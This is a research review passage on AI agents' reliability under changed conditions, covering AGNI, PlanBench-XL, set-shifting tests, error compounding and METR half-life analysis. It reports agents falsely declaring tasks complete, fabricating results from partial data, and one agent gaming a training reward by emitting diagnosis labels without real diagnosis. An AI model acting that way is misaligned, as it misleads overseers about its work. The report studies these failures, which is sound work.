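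A language model could also write the extra inputs. GPT-5.6-luna was given the release note and the requirements but not the program, and using up to three of its inputs per task cut the share of wrong repairs released to 7.0%. The researchers had planned to use only the inputs for which the model said the old output was still correct. With that filter, the share was higher, at 15.7%, because the model tended to reject the inputs that exposed the change.

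The results were less reassuring when models wrote whole programs themselves. Among wrong programs that ran without an error, the extra input cut the share released from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. For GPT-5.6-luna, a stronger model, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are uncertain, but its mistakes seem to have been harder to catch.

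For the invoice agent, the equivalent of the extra input would be a test invoice for one of the services whose tax rate has just changed. A hundred ordinary invoices could all come out right without testing the new rule.

### AGNI: changing what a working strategy relied on

Studies of single faults show where agents miss a problem, but not how often they finish the task after a change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) followed the whole process, from the change to the end of the task, in agents that type commands into a computer terminal.

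They study "environmental novelty", a change that leaves the goal the same but breaks an assumption that a working strategy relied on. For example, an agent might save its result in a folder called /workspace, on the unstated assumption that it can write there. If the folder becomes read-only, the original commands fail, but the agent can still complete the task by restoring write access.

A random change to a computer would often be irrelevant to the task or make it impossible. The researchers therefore built a system called AGNI, which uses GPT-5.5 to create the changes in several steps:

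1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the records of these attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as a file's location or a command's behaviour.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions, and builds a modified environment together with a new solution. The instructions and the test for success stay the same.
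4. AGNI runs both solutions in the modified environment. The new one has to succeed and the original one has to fail.
5. GPT-5.5 makes eight fresh attempts without being told about the change. At least one has to succeed, and the records must show that the successful attempts dealt with the change and didn't cheat.

This produced 345 pairs of original and changed tasks for evaluation, drawn from the existing collections Endless Terminals, TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models tried each version five times.

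The adaptation gap is the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the changed versions, in percentage points. On Endless Terminals, the seven models solved an average of 84.1% of the original tasks and 53.4% of the changed ones, a gap of 30.7 points. On TB-Lite, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6%, a gap of 26.0 points. On Terminal-Bench 2, it fell from 56.2% to 39.8%, a gap of 16.5 points when calculated from unrounded figures.

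GPT-5.5, the strongest of the seven on the original tasks, saw its success rate fall from 97.0% to 74.5% on Endless Terminals, from 88.8% to 79.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, and from 93.2% to 71.7% on the other benchmark. Its failure rate rose more than eightfold on Endless Terminals, from 3.0% to 25.5%, but less than doubled on Terminal-Bench 2, from 11.2% to 20.3%.

The table shows the results on Endless Terminals. The last two columns give the share of attempts on changed tasks in which the agent repeated a failed approach, and the share in which it declared itself finished right after a step that had failed or only partly worked. All figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

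| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap | Repeated a failed approach | Stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 32.6 | 15.2 | 20 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 49.2 | 27.8 | 21 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 36.4 | 40.7 | 16 |
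| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 28.1 | 31 |

Some models ranked differently on the original and changed tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks, but more than 12 points lower than either on the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than Grok-4.20 on the original tasks and lower on the changed ones. A company that chose an agent by its score on the original tasks could therefore get the one that copes worse with change.

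A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a model that fails most of the original tasks has a score that can't fall much further. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 had a gap of only 14.3 points, but it had solved just 21.1% of the original tasks.

These gaps don't show how often agents would fail in practice, because AGNI kept only changes that defeated a known solution and dropped the many that would have made no difference. They also don't show how often real tools change in ways that matter. The selection affects GPT-5.5's own scores too, though it is hard to say in which direction. The changes targeted assumptions that GPT-5.5 had made, which should lower them, but AGNI also discarded every task that GPT-5.5 could not solve in eight attempts.

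GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice. The study used the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, and newer models have appeared since.

### Telling the agent what has changed

Singh and colleagues also ran the changed tasks with one addition to the instructions, a statement of exactly what had changed. It gave no advice on what to do about it. If P is the success rate in each condition, the share of the gap that this recovers is

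(P_told − P_changed) / (P_original − P_changed)

The hypothetical invoice agent's success rate is 98% on familiar invoices and 80% on unfamiliar ones, a gap of 18 points. If notifying the agent of each change raised its success rate on unfamiliar invoices to 92%, that would recover 12 of the 18 points, or two thirds.

On Endless Terminals, telling the agent about the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. The models could therefore do most of the lost tasks once they knew what had changed. The rest of the gap remains because the new conditions are difficult to work under even when the agent knows about them.

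In over 90% of attempts, agents used the tool or file that had changed, so the records mostly don't support the conclusion that they overlooked the changes. With a notice, the agent also learns the cause of the problem before it commits to a plan.

### Recognising a problem without finding its cause

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step in the records so they could see where the attempts went wrong. An agent "recognised" a change if it treated the evidence as unexpected, "diagnosed" it if it identified the changed condition well enough to respond, and "revised" its strategy if it got past the obstacle with a new method.

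| Share of attempts on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised changes equally often. GPT-5.5 then almost always found the cause, whereas Grok-4.20's rate fell by about 25 points from recognition to diagnosis and by another 8 from diagnosis to a working revision. GPT-5.5 judged both models' records, including its own, which might have biased the labels somewhat. But the difference is consistent with the models' success rates, which come from automatic tests.

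Agents sometimes got past the obstacle without diagnosing it, but they completed the task less often when they did. Grok-4.20 passed 64% of attempts when it diagnosed the change before revising its strategy, and 20% when it revised without a diagnosis. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 96% and 68%. Some tasks may be easier both to diagnose and to finish, so the gap doesn't prove that diagnosis caused the success.

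An agent can suspect that a result is wrong and still fail to find the cause, as happened in one of the changed tasks. The agent had to count the lines in log files that contained the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The files had been changed to a text encoding that put an extra zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 found the zero counts suspicious, but it repeated much the same search and reported that the words didn't occur. In another, GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, also doubted the zeros, but it inspected the raw bytes. That showed it how the text was stored, so it could decode the files and get the right counts of 4, 3 and 8.

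An agent can also notice a problem but misidentify its cause. A task required one configuration file per software release, but someone had apparently pasted the spreadsheet's header row into the middle of the data. In one attempt, GPT-OSS-120B's script treated that row as a fourth release. The agent noticed that there were four files instead of three, but it attributed the extra file to a blank line and never opened the spreadsheet. It tried to delete a file but used the wrong name, saw that there were still four, and declared the task complete.

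The models that adapted better also took more extra turns when a task was changed. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on the originals, while GPT-OSS-120B, Grok-4.20 and Mistral-Large-3 averaged less than one more. An agent that takes about as many turns as usual after a change may therefore not have dealt with it.

### Does more reasoning help?

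The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed, partly because the studies measured different things. In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. Only one of the three model pairs, Qwen, showed a clear difference in both noticing and changing course, and three pairs are too few for a general conclusion.

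Kraishan's measure is also limited to what an agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it. If reasoning models leave faults unmentioned more often, that would explain why they seemed to notice less but changed course more.

When Kaynar and colleagues removed step-by-step reasoning from their agents, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and with partial data from 38% to 52%. Writing out its reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it.

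In the AGNI tests, raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B also improved, but its gap narrowed only from 52.8 to 48.9 points. Kimi-2.6, however, did best at medium effort. More reasoning probably helps an agent use a sign that something is wrong, but it is less clear that it helps the agent spot a wrong value that looks normal.

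### Holding on to old rules

Some changes show up only as worse results that gradually accumulate. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. For each case in a series from a field such as finance or healthcare, the agent chose one of four responses, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determined which response was best. The agent could try out invented cases to learn the rule, and it received a score for each decision.

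Partway through, the rule changed without notice. One factor stopped mattering, another replaced it, and the effect of a third reversed. The same case now required a different response, which is known as concept shift.

On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, the six models that had learned something lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch of cases after the change. They recovered only partly, and in the last two batches they were still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their own earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes that the researchers could compare, the agent described the rule identically before and after the change.

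When agents had to test a minimum number of invented cases, the average number they tested rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but their average score fell by 2.0 points. They did better when they could look back at cases they had already decided, which suggests that they had trouble choosing informative tests. They were also better at noticing that a new factor had started to matter than that a familiar factor's effect had reversed.

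Agents can keep following a routine even when they can see it failing. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agents had to schedule meetings using three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at any time, and calls to the others returned a failure. The group that worked changed up to three times over 90 turns.

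When the working tools changed to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns, compared with 98% when the working group stayed the same at that point. The rates were 66% and 94% for DeepSeek-v4-pro, 60% and 100% for MiMo-v2.5, and 39% and 80% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The weaker models often settled into a fixed routine that left out the only tools that worked.

GPT-5.5 did well largely by hedging. It usually called the working tools but kept calling the broken ones too, so only about a quarter of its calls after this change went to the working tools. This keeps tasks moving but requires extra calls, and it would be a poor strategy for an agent whose tools send payments.

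Ye then added an explicit policy to the instructions, telling the agent to reuse the tool that worked last and to switch groups after a failure. To measure the effect, Ye multiplied together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the policy, GPT-5.5's result rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-v4-pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's result rose only from 0.25 to 0.32, and MiMo-v2.5's only from 0.13 to 0.15.

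Ye's instruction worked well for two of the models, although Kraishan's instruction to check every result had no effect. Ye's agents got a clear failure signal and only needed a rule for responding to it. An agent that has accepted a wrong exchange rate gets no such signal, so a rule about what to do after a failure would never apply.

### Training agents to adapt

If agents adapt badly because their training environments rarely changed, training on changed environments should help. Singh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on tasks from Endless Terminals. They compared three training sets of 8,000 tasks each. One contained only ordinary tasks. The "unpaired" set contained 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others. The "paired" set contained both the ordinary and changed versions of the same 4,000 tasks. None of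 the sets included the test tasks.

| Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 points |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 points |
| Unpaired changed tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 points |
| Paired changed tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 points |

Ordinary training improved success on the original tasks by about 20 percentage points but on the changed ones by only 4, so the gap widened. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed ones raised success on changed test tasks from 11.1% to about 28% and barely lowered it on the original ones. The amount of training data was the same, so the improvement must have come from its content. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, showed a similar pattern, with success on changed tasks rising from 24.6% with ordinary training to 35.5% with pairs of original and changed tasks.

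It is less certain how far this carries over to other kinds of change. AGNI created the changes for both training and testing, so the two sets may resemble each other in ways that real changes would not. On changed tasks from TB-Lite, a separate and harder collection, paired training nearly doubled Qwen3-8B's success rate, but only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Lv and colleagues likewise found that training on one kind of surprise mostly helped with the same kind.

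The researchers improved the results further by making the agent label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Trained this way on the paired tasks, Qwen3-8B solved 37.9% of the changed tasks and 64.3% of the original ones. It was far more successful on both than before any of this training, but the gap between them, at 26.4 points, was not much smaller.

They also tried to reward good habits directly. One scheme gave the agent extra credit for trying new fixes after a failure if it had first labelled a step as diagnosing or revising. The share of failures soon followed by a step with one of these labels rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But the share of commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The agent had learned to produce the labels and attempted fixes that earned credit, which did not depend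 on whether its diagnosis was right.

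## How small mistakes add up over a long task

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong, so an agent that is very reliable at each step can still fail often. In the simplest model, each step goes wrong with probability e, whatever happened before, and a single slip ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of n steps with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

At a slip rate of 1%, the hypothetical invoice agent would get all 20 steps right only about 82% of the time, yet it fails on only 2% of familiar invoices. It could still have that slip rate if it caught most of its slips in time, for example by noticing that the bank details belong to another firm and looking up the supplier again.

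### Slips that nobody catches

If the agent catches and repairs a share c of its slips, only the others count, and its failure rate is

1 − (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

The table applies this to the 20 steps of an invoice, with invented rates.

| Conditions | Slips per step | Share caught | Uncaught slips per step | Failed invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 2% |
| More slips, same catching | 2.5% | 90% | 0.25% | 5% |
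| Same slips, worse catching | 1% | 55% | 0.45% | 9% |
| Unfamiliar | 2.5% | 55% | 1.125% | 20% |

In unfamiliar conditions, the agent still gets 97.5% of its steps right and catches more than half of its slips. But it makes 2.5 times as many slips as in familiar conditions, and each one is 4.5 times as likely to go uncaught. Uncaught slips therefore become about 11 times as common, which is enough to raise the failure rate tenfold.

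Other pairs of rates would give the same totals, so a failure rate alone doesn't show whether an agent makes more mistakes or catches fewer of them. A change plausibly makes both worse, since some changes produce wrong values that look normal, and Kraishan's agents noticed these much less often than explicit errors.

The formula also gives the longest task that an agent can do at a required level of reliability. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write p for the chance of getting a step right and s for the required success rate, and obtain a length of about

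ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point per step therefore lets the agent attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, and Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made up of short tasks can hide such progress. The same arithmetic applies when conditions get worse. Counting only uncaught slips, the invoice agent has an even chance of getting through 693 steps in familiar conditions and about 61 in unfamiliar ones.

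### When one mistake leads to the next

So far we have assumed that a slip at step 6 doesn't affect the chance of a slip at step 7. This is often unrealistic for an agent, because a mistake can take it into a situation that its training didn't cover.

Researchers have worked out the consequences for imitation learning, in which a learner copies the recorded actions of an expert. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability e in the situations that the expert's recordings cover. In the worst case, it is lost after its first mistake and gets every later step wrong too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument for a task of H steps:

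1. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability e(1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹.
2. It then gets that step and all later ones wrong, which makes H − t + 1 wrong steps.
3. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore He + (H − 1)e(1 − e) + … + e(1 − e)ᴴ⁻¹.
4. Replacing every factor of (1 − e) with 1 can only increase this sum, which gives at most e × H(H + 1)/2, and that is no more than H²e.

The number of wrong steps also can't exceed H, so the bound is the smaller of H and H²e.

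When e is 0.1%, a learner that gets lost in this way makes an average of 0.21 wrong steps in a 20-step task and 0.81 in a 40-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the average. If its mistakes were independent, the averages would be 0.02 and 0.04.

The chance of making at least one mistake in 20 steps is about 2%, whether or not a mistake causes the agent to get lost. If any mistake means the task has failed, getting lost makes the failure worse but no more common. For example, once an invoice goes to the wrong supplier, the task has failed, but the agent may go on to match the invoice with the wrong purchase order and record the payment against the wrong account, and somebody has to undo all of that. If the agent could have caught its mistake, getting lost can also raise the failure rate, because a lost agent is less likely to recover.

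Ross and Bagnell proved the quadratic bound in 2010. Ross and colleagues restate it as a limit on how much worse the learner can perform than the expert, and note that on some tasks the gap does grow with the square of the length of the task.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The learner gets lost because the recordings contain only situations that the expert reached. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

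1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let this policy carry out the task and record the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat from step 2.

For the invoice agent, an accountant would review the agent's own attempts and, where it had opened the wrong supplier's record, write down how to get back to the right one. Recordings of a careful accountant at work might never show this kind of recovery. Lv and colleagues similarly trained an agent on recorded recoveries from unexpected tool messages, but they invented those messages, whereas DAgger collects surprises from the learner's own attempts.

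With DAgger, the learner's extra cost is at most about u × H × e, where H is the length of the task, e is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If one mistake can spoil everything that follows, u can be as large as H, and the cost can again grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

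Rajaraman and colleagues showed that no method can avoid quadratic growth on every task. For any learner there is a task on which it loses at least about

|S|H² / N

compared with the expert, where |S| is the number of possible situations and N is the number of attempts it learns from. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert for advice throughout those N attempts, so in the worst case DAgger has no advantage over copying recordings.

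*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains where the bound comes from. At each step, the chance that the learner doesn't know what the expert would do is about |S|/N. By step t, the chance that it has made a mistake is about |S|t/N, and in these tasks it can't recover. Adding up these chances over all H steps gives the H² in the bound.

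They also proved that the loss grows more slowly, with H to the power 1.5, if the learner knows in advance what each action leads to. It can then plan a way back after a mistake. For a task of 100 steps, this reduces the factor from 10,000 to 1,000. An agent whose tools have just changed lacks this advantage, because part of what it knew about the results of its actions is now wrong.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

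Errors can grow even faster when an agent chooses from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel or the force of a motor. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied stable systems, in which the effect of a small push dies away by itself. They proved that a learner's errors in use can still exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This applies if both the expert and the learner follow smooth rules with no randomness.

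The proof uses two systems that the learner can't tell apart from its data. Each has its own expert, whose corrections stabilize that system but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth rule that does imitate the expert well makes at least one of the systems unstable, and small errors then grow by some factor at every step. If that factor were 1.1, an error would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps and nearly 14,000 times as large after 100. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands eventually worked better than every policy the researchers had trained.

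The growth depends on the form of the policy. Simchowitz and colleagues found that a policy can avoid it by committing to several actions at a time or by using a diffusion model, which generates actions partly at random. Both techniques are already popular in robotics. Ordinary imitation also avoids it if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. The result matters most for robots, since an office agent mostly chooses among separate options, such as which record to open.

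### Reasons for less pessimism

For agents that choose among separate options, the quadratic bound is often too gloomy. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much depends on how the learner measures its errors in training. The older analysis counts wrong actions. Foster and colleagues studied the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action and is common in training language models. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's loss is then at most about

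R × log|Π| / N

R is the largest total reward that an attempt can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and N is the number of recorded attempts. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. If an attempt earns one point for paying an invoice correctly and nothing otherwise, R is 1 however many steps the payment takes. If every step can earn a point, R equals H, the number of steps, and the loss grows in proportion to the length instead of its square.

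The proof gets this improvement by bounding how far the learner's whole attempts differ from the expert's, rather than bounding the chance of a mistake at a single step and then multiplying. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly as the task got longer. Results for generating text were similar but less clear-cut.

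This is consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, because Foster and colleagues assume that the learner uses one policy throughout, so what it learns at one step helps at the others. If every step needs its own rule, log|Π| grows with the number of steps, and the quadratic dependence on the number of steps returns. It can also return when the expert acts partly at random.

The bound also assumes that the learner works in the same environment as the expert did, and this assumption matters more for an agent in changed conditions. If the accounting software has changed since the expert was recorded, the bound no longer applies, even if the learner copied the expert perfectly.

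The other reason for optimism is that some mistakes can be reversed. Foster and colleagues use the term "recoverability parameter" for the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. It is the same idea as the u in DAgger's guarantee. In the invoice task, an agent that opens the wrong supplier's record at step 6 needs only one more look-up if it notices, but a payment to the wrong account at step 18 may be impossible to get back. A check is therefore most valuable just before the payment, when all the earlier mistakes are still easy to fix.

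### Language models and their own earlier errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a language model makes more mistakes simply because its earlier ones are still in its input. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task repeated this simple operation and needed no planning or outside knowledge.

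Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just an early error carried forward.

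Sinha and colleagues tested two possible reasons why a model's accuracy fell over a long task. The text it had to read was getting longer, and that text contained more and more wrong answers. To measure each effect separately, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and chose what share of these were wrong. Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length had an effect of its own. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call "self-conditioning".

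Making models larger solved only the problem with length. Very large models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they also got worse as it contained more errors. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

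Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. The models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. For models that didn't reason, removing the earlier turns from the input helped, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

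The task is artificial, and reading its own wrong sums is only a small part of what can go wrong for an agent. But Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including a simulated online shop. If the invoice agent handles many invoices in one session, starting each one with a clean history would be sensible. This is harder within a single invoice, because the agent needs the results of its earlier steps.

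### The same steps in a longer task

A reasoning model can still make more errors on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. The 24-step chains were identical to the first halves of the 48-step chains. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Zhao found the same effect in three further experiments. In one, a different model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points less likely to get the first 48 steps right when the task had 96 steps.

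The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads). They accounted for about half of the effect on gpt-oss-20b.

The second half of a chain also went worse than the first. In Zhao's first experiment, if the second half had gone as well as the first, the share of 48-step runs with no mistake would have been about 50 percentage points higher.

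When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, the model's error rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting a long job into shorter tasks could therefore help, if something checks the result at each break. A wrong supplier at step 8 would still spoil everything after it, even if step 9 began a new task.

The experiments tested only two fairly small models on one kind of arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be quite different for other agents. But the results show that a slip rate measured on short tasks can underestimate the rate on long ones, even when the steps are identical.

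### Do agents have a half-life?

Researchers often know only whether an agent finished a task, not where it went wrong. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering, and recorded how long each takes a person. It then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, this was 59 minutes. METR has since measured much longer task lengths for newer models.

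Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these results. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. This chance is called the hazard, and if it is constant, an agent with a half-life of T completes a task of length t with probability

2^(−t/T)

This is the same formula as for independent steps, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

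The model has only one number to fit for each agent, and Ord found that it matched METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. The model predicts that an agent can do tasks about a third as long if it has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That is about a quarter as long, which is reasonably close to the prediction given the noise in the data.

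People fit the model less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their hazard were constant, their success rate would have halved with every additional 1.5 hours, falling to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. This may be because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. But the data also combine people of different ability, and the more able ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

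In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about AI agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

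The difference matters most when a company needs high reliability. The table shows the longest task that an agent with a half-life of 59 minutes could do at each success rate, calculated from the two formulas.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 99% | 51 seconds | 3 seconds |

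Ord points out that METR's own type of curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve, but gives an estimate 20 times as long for the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time. He therefore considers such figures deeply uncertain.

The value of k also doesn't necessarily show how the hazard changes during a task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard within every task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 4 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 55% of one-hour tasks and 38% of two-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard, the second figure would be only 30%. The hazard seems to fall only because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

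Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao worked it out in full. In Zhao's model, a fitted k of 0.6 means only that the true value within a task is at least 0.6, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations, because they show how much of the failure comes from tasks that are hard for the agent every time. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no good evidence of a falling hazard. The results for five leading models in METR's older data pointed to a rising one. However, this conclusion assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as the same steps in a short task, and Zhao's arithmetic experiments show that this can be false.

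The half-life is a useful rule of thumb for tasks that an agent completes about half the time. It is poor evidence about whether agents get more or less reliable as they work, and a company shouldn't use it to decide which tasks an agent can do 99% of the time.

### PlanBench-XL: getting lost among 1,665 tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tracked where agents went wrong in longer tasks. It has 327 tasks from a simulated retail business with 1,665 tools. Agents find tools as they go by describing what they need to a search function, which returns up to 30 at a time, and then use the result of one tool as the input to another. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine tool calls, and an agent has up to 100 turns.

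Some of the tools are unreliable, as noted in their descriptions. Under these default conditions, Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 77.06% of the tasks, the most of the ten models. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90%, and two small open models solved none. Success rates were generally lower on tasks whose shortest solution was longer.

The researchers then blocked some of the tools that lay on a route to the answer. When the agent searched for a blocked tool, it got a substitute of one of three kinds:

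- An explicit failure, which returns an error message.
- A silent failure, such as a tool for checking refunds that reports the refund status as "tuna".
- A misleading tool, which does something related but different, such as looking up the status of an order instead of a refund.

At least one route to the answer always stayed open. When only one was left, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 51.90% to about 30%. Under the most severe blocking, which left only the longest route, it fell to 11.36%. Some of this last drop would occur even if the agent were equally good at every step, because a longer route gives it more chances to make a mistake. The study doesn't measure how much of the drop is due to the route's length.

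Silent failures did the most harm to all four models the researchers compared in this way. Agents never passed the error message from an explicit failure to a later tool, but after a silent failure they used the false value in a later call 42.2% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 55.9% of the time. Every later call that relies on such a value can look normal. Misleading tools caused much less trouble because agents usually recognised from the descriptions that these tools did the wrong job.

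Agents also got lost when nothing was blocked. Liu and colleagues counted a tool call as progress if it produced a new piece of information that some route to the answer required. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's classified failures under default conditions, and 71.3% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again. Failed attempts in which the agent started making progress again for a while were rare, at 3.0% across the four models analysed.

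This looks much like the learner in the imitation proof that is lost after its first mistake. However, these figures cover only failed attempts. They leave out agents that took a wrong turn but recovered and solved the task, so they don't show how often a wrong turn leads to failure.

Before 78.0% of the unhelpful calls in failed attempts, the agent had already found at least one tool that would have moved it forward. Agents tended to choose tools from their latest searches, while the useful one had often turned up earlier. Forgetting can't fully explain these errors, because in 42.5% of cases a useful tool appeared again in recent search results after the agent had gone off course, and agents still often failed to choose it.

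The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its default failures, excluding formatting failures, even though it was told that every task had a solution. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered with a wrong value in 81.7% of its failures, and Gemini-3.5-Flash kept searching without result in 90.8%.

GPT-5.4 often gave up, and Liu and colleagues tested whether trying for longer would help agents on the blocked tasks. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, they sent it a message telling it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. This is more help than an agent would get in practice, because the message appeared only when the answer was wrong. Even so, most models improved by less than five percentage points and stayed far below their success rates without blocking.

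## How performance falls as the world changes over time

Conditions can change gradually or suddenly. Suppose suppliers redesign their documents one by one, and each month another 1% of the hypothetical invoice agent's work becomes unfamiliar. The agent's failure rate then rises from 2% to about 4.2% over a year. A company that regularly checks a sample of payments has a fair chance of noticing the trend.

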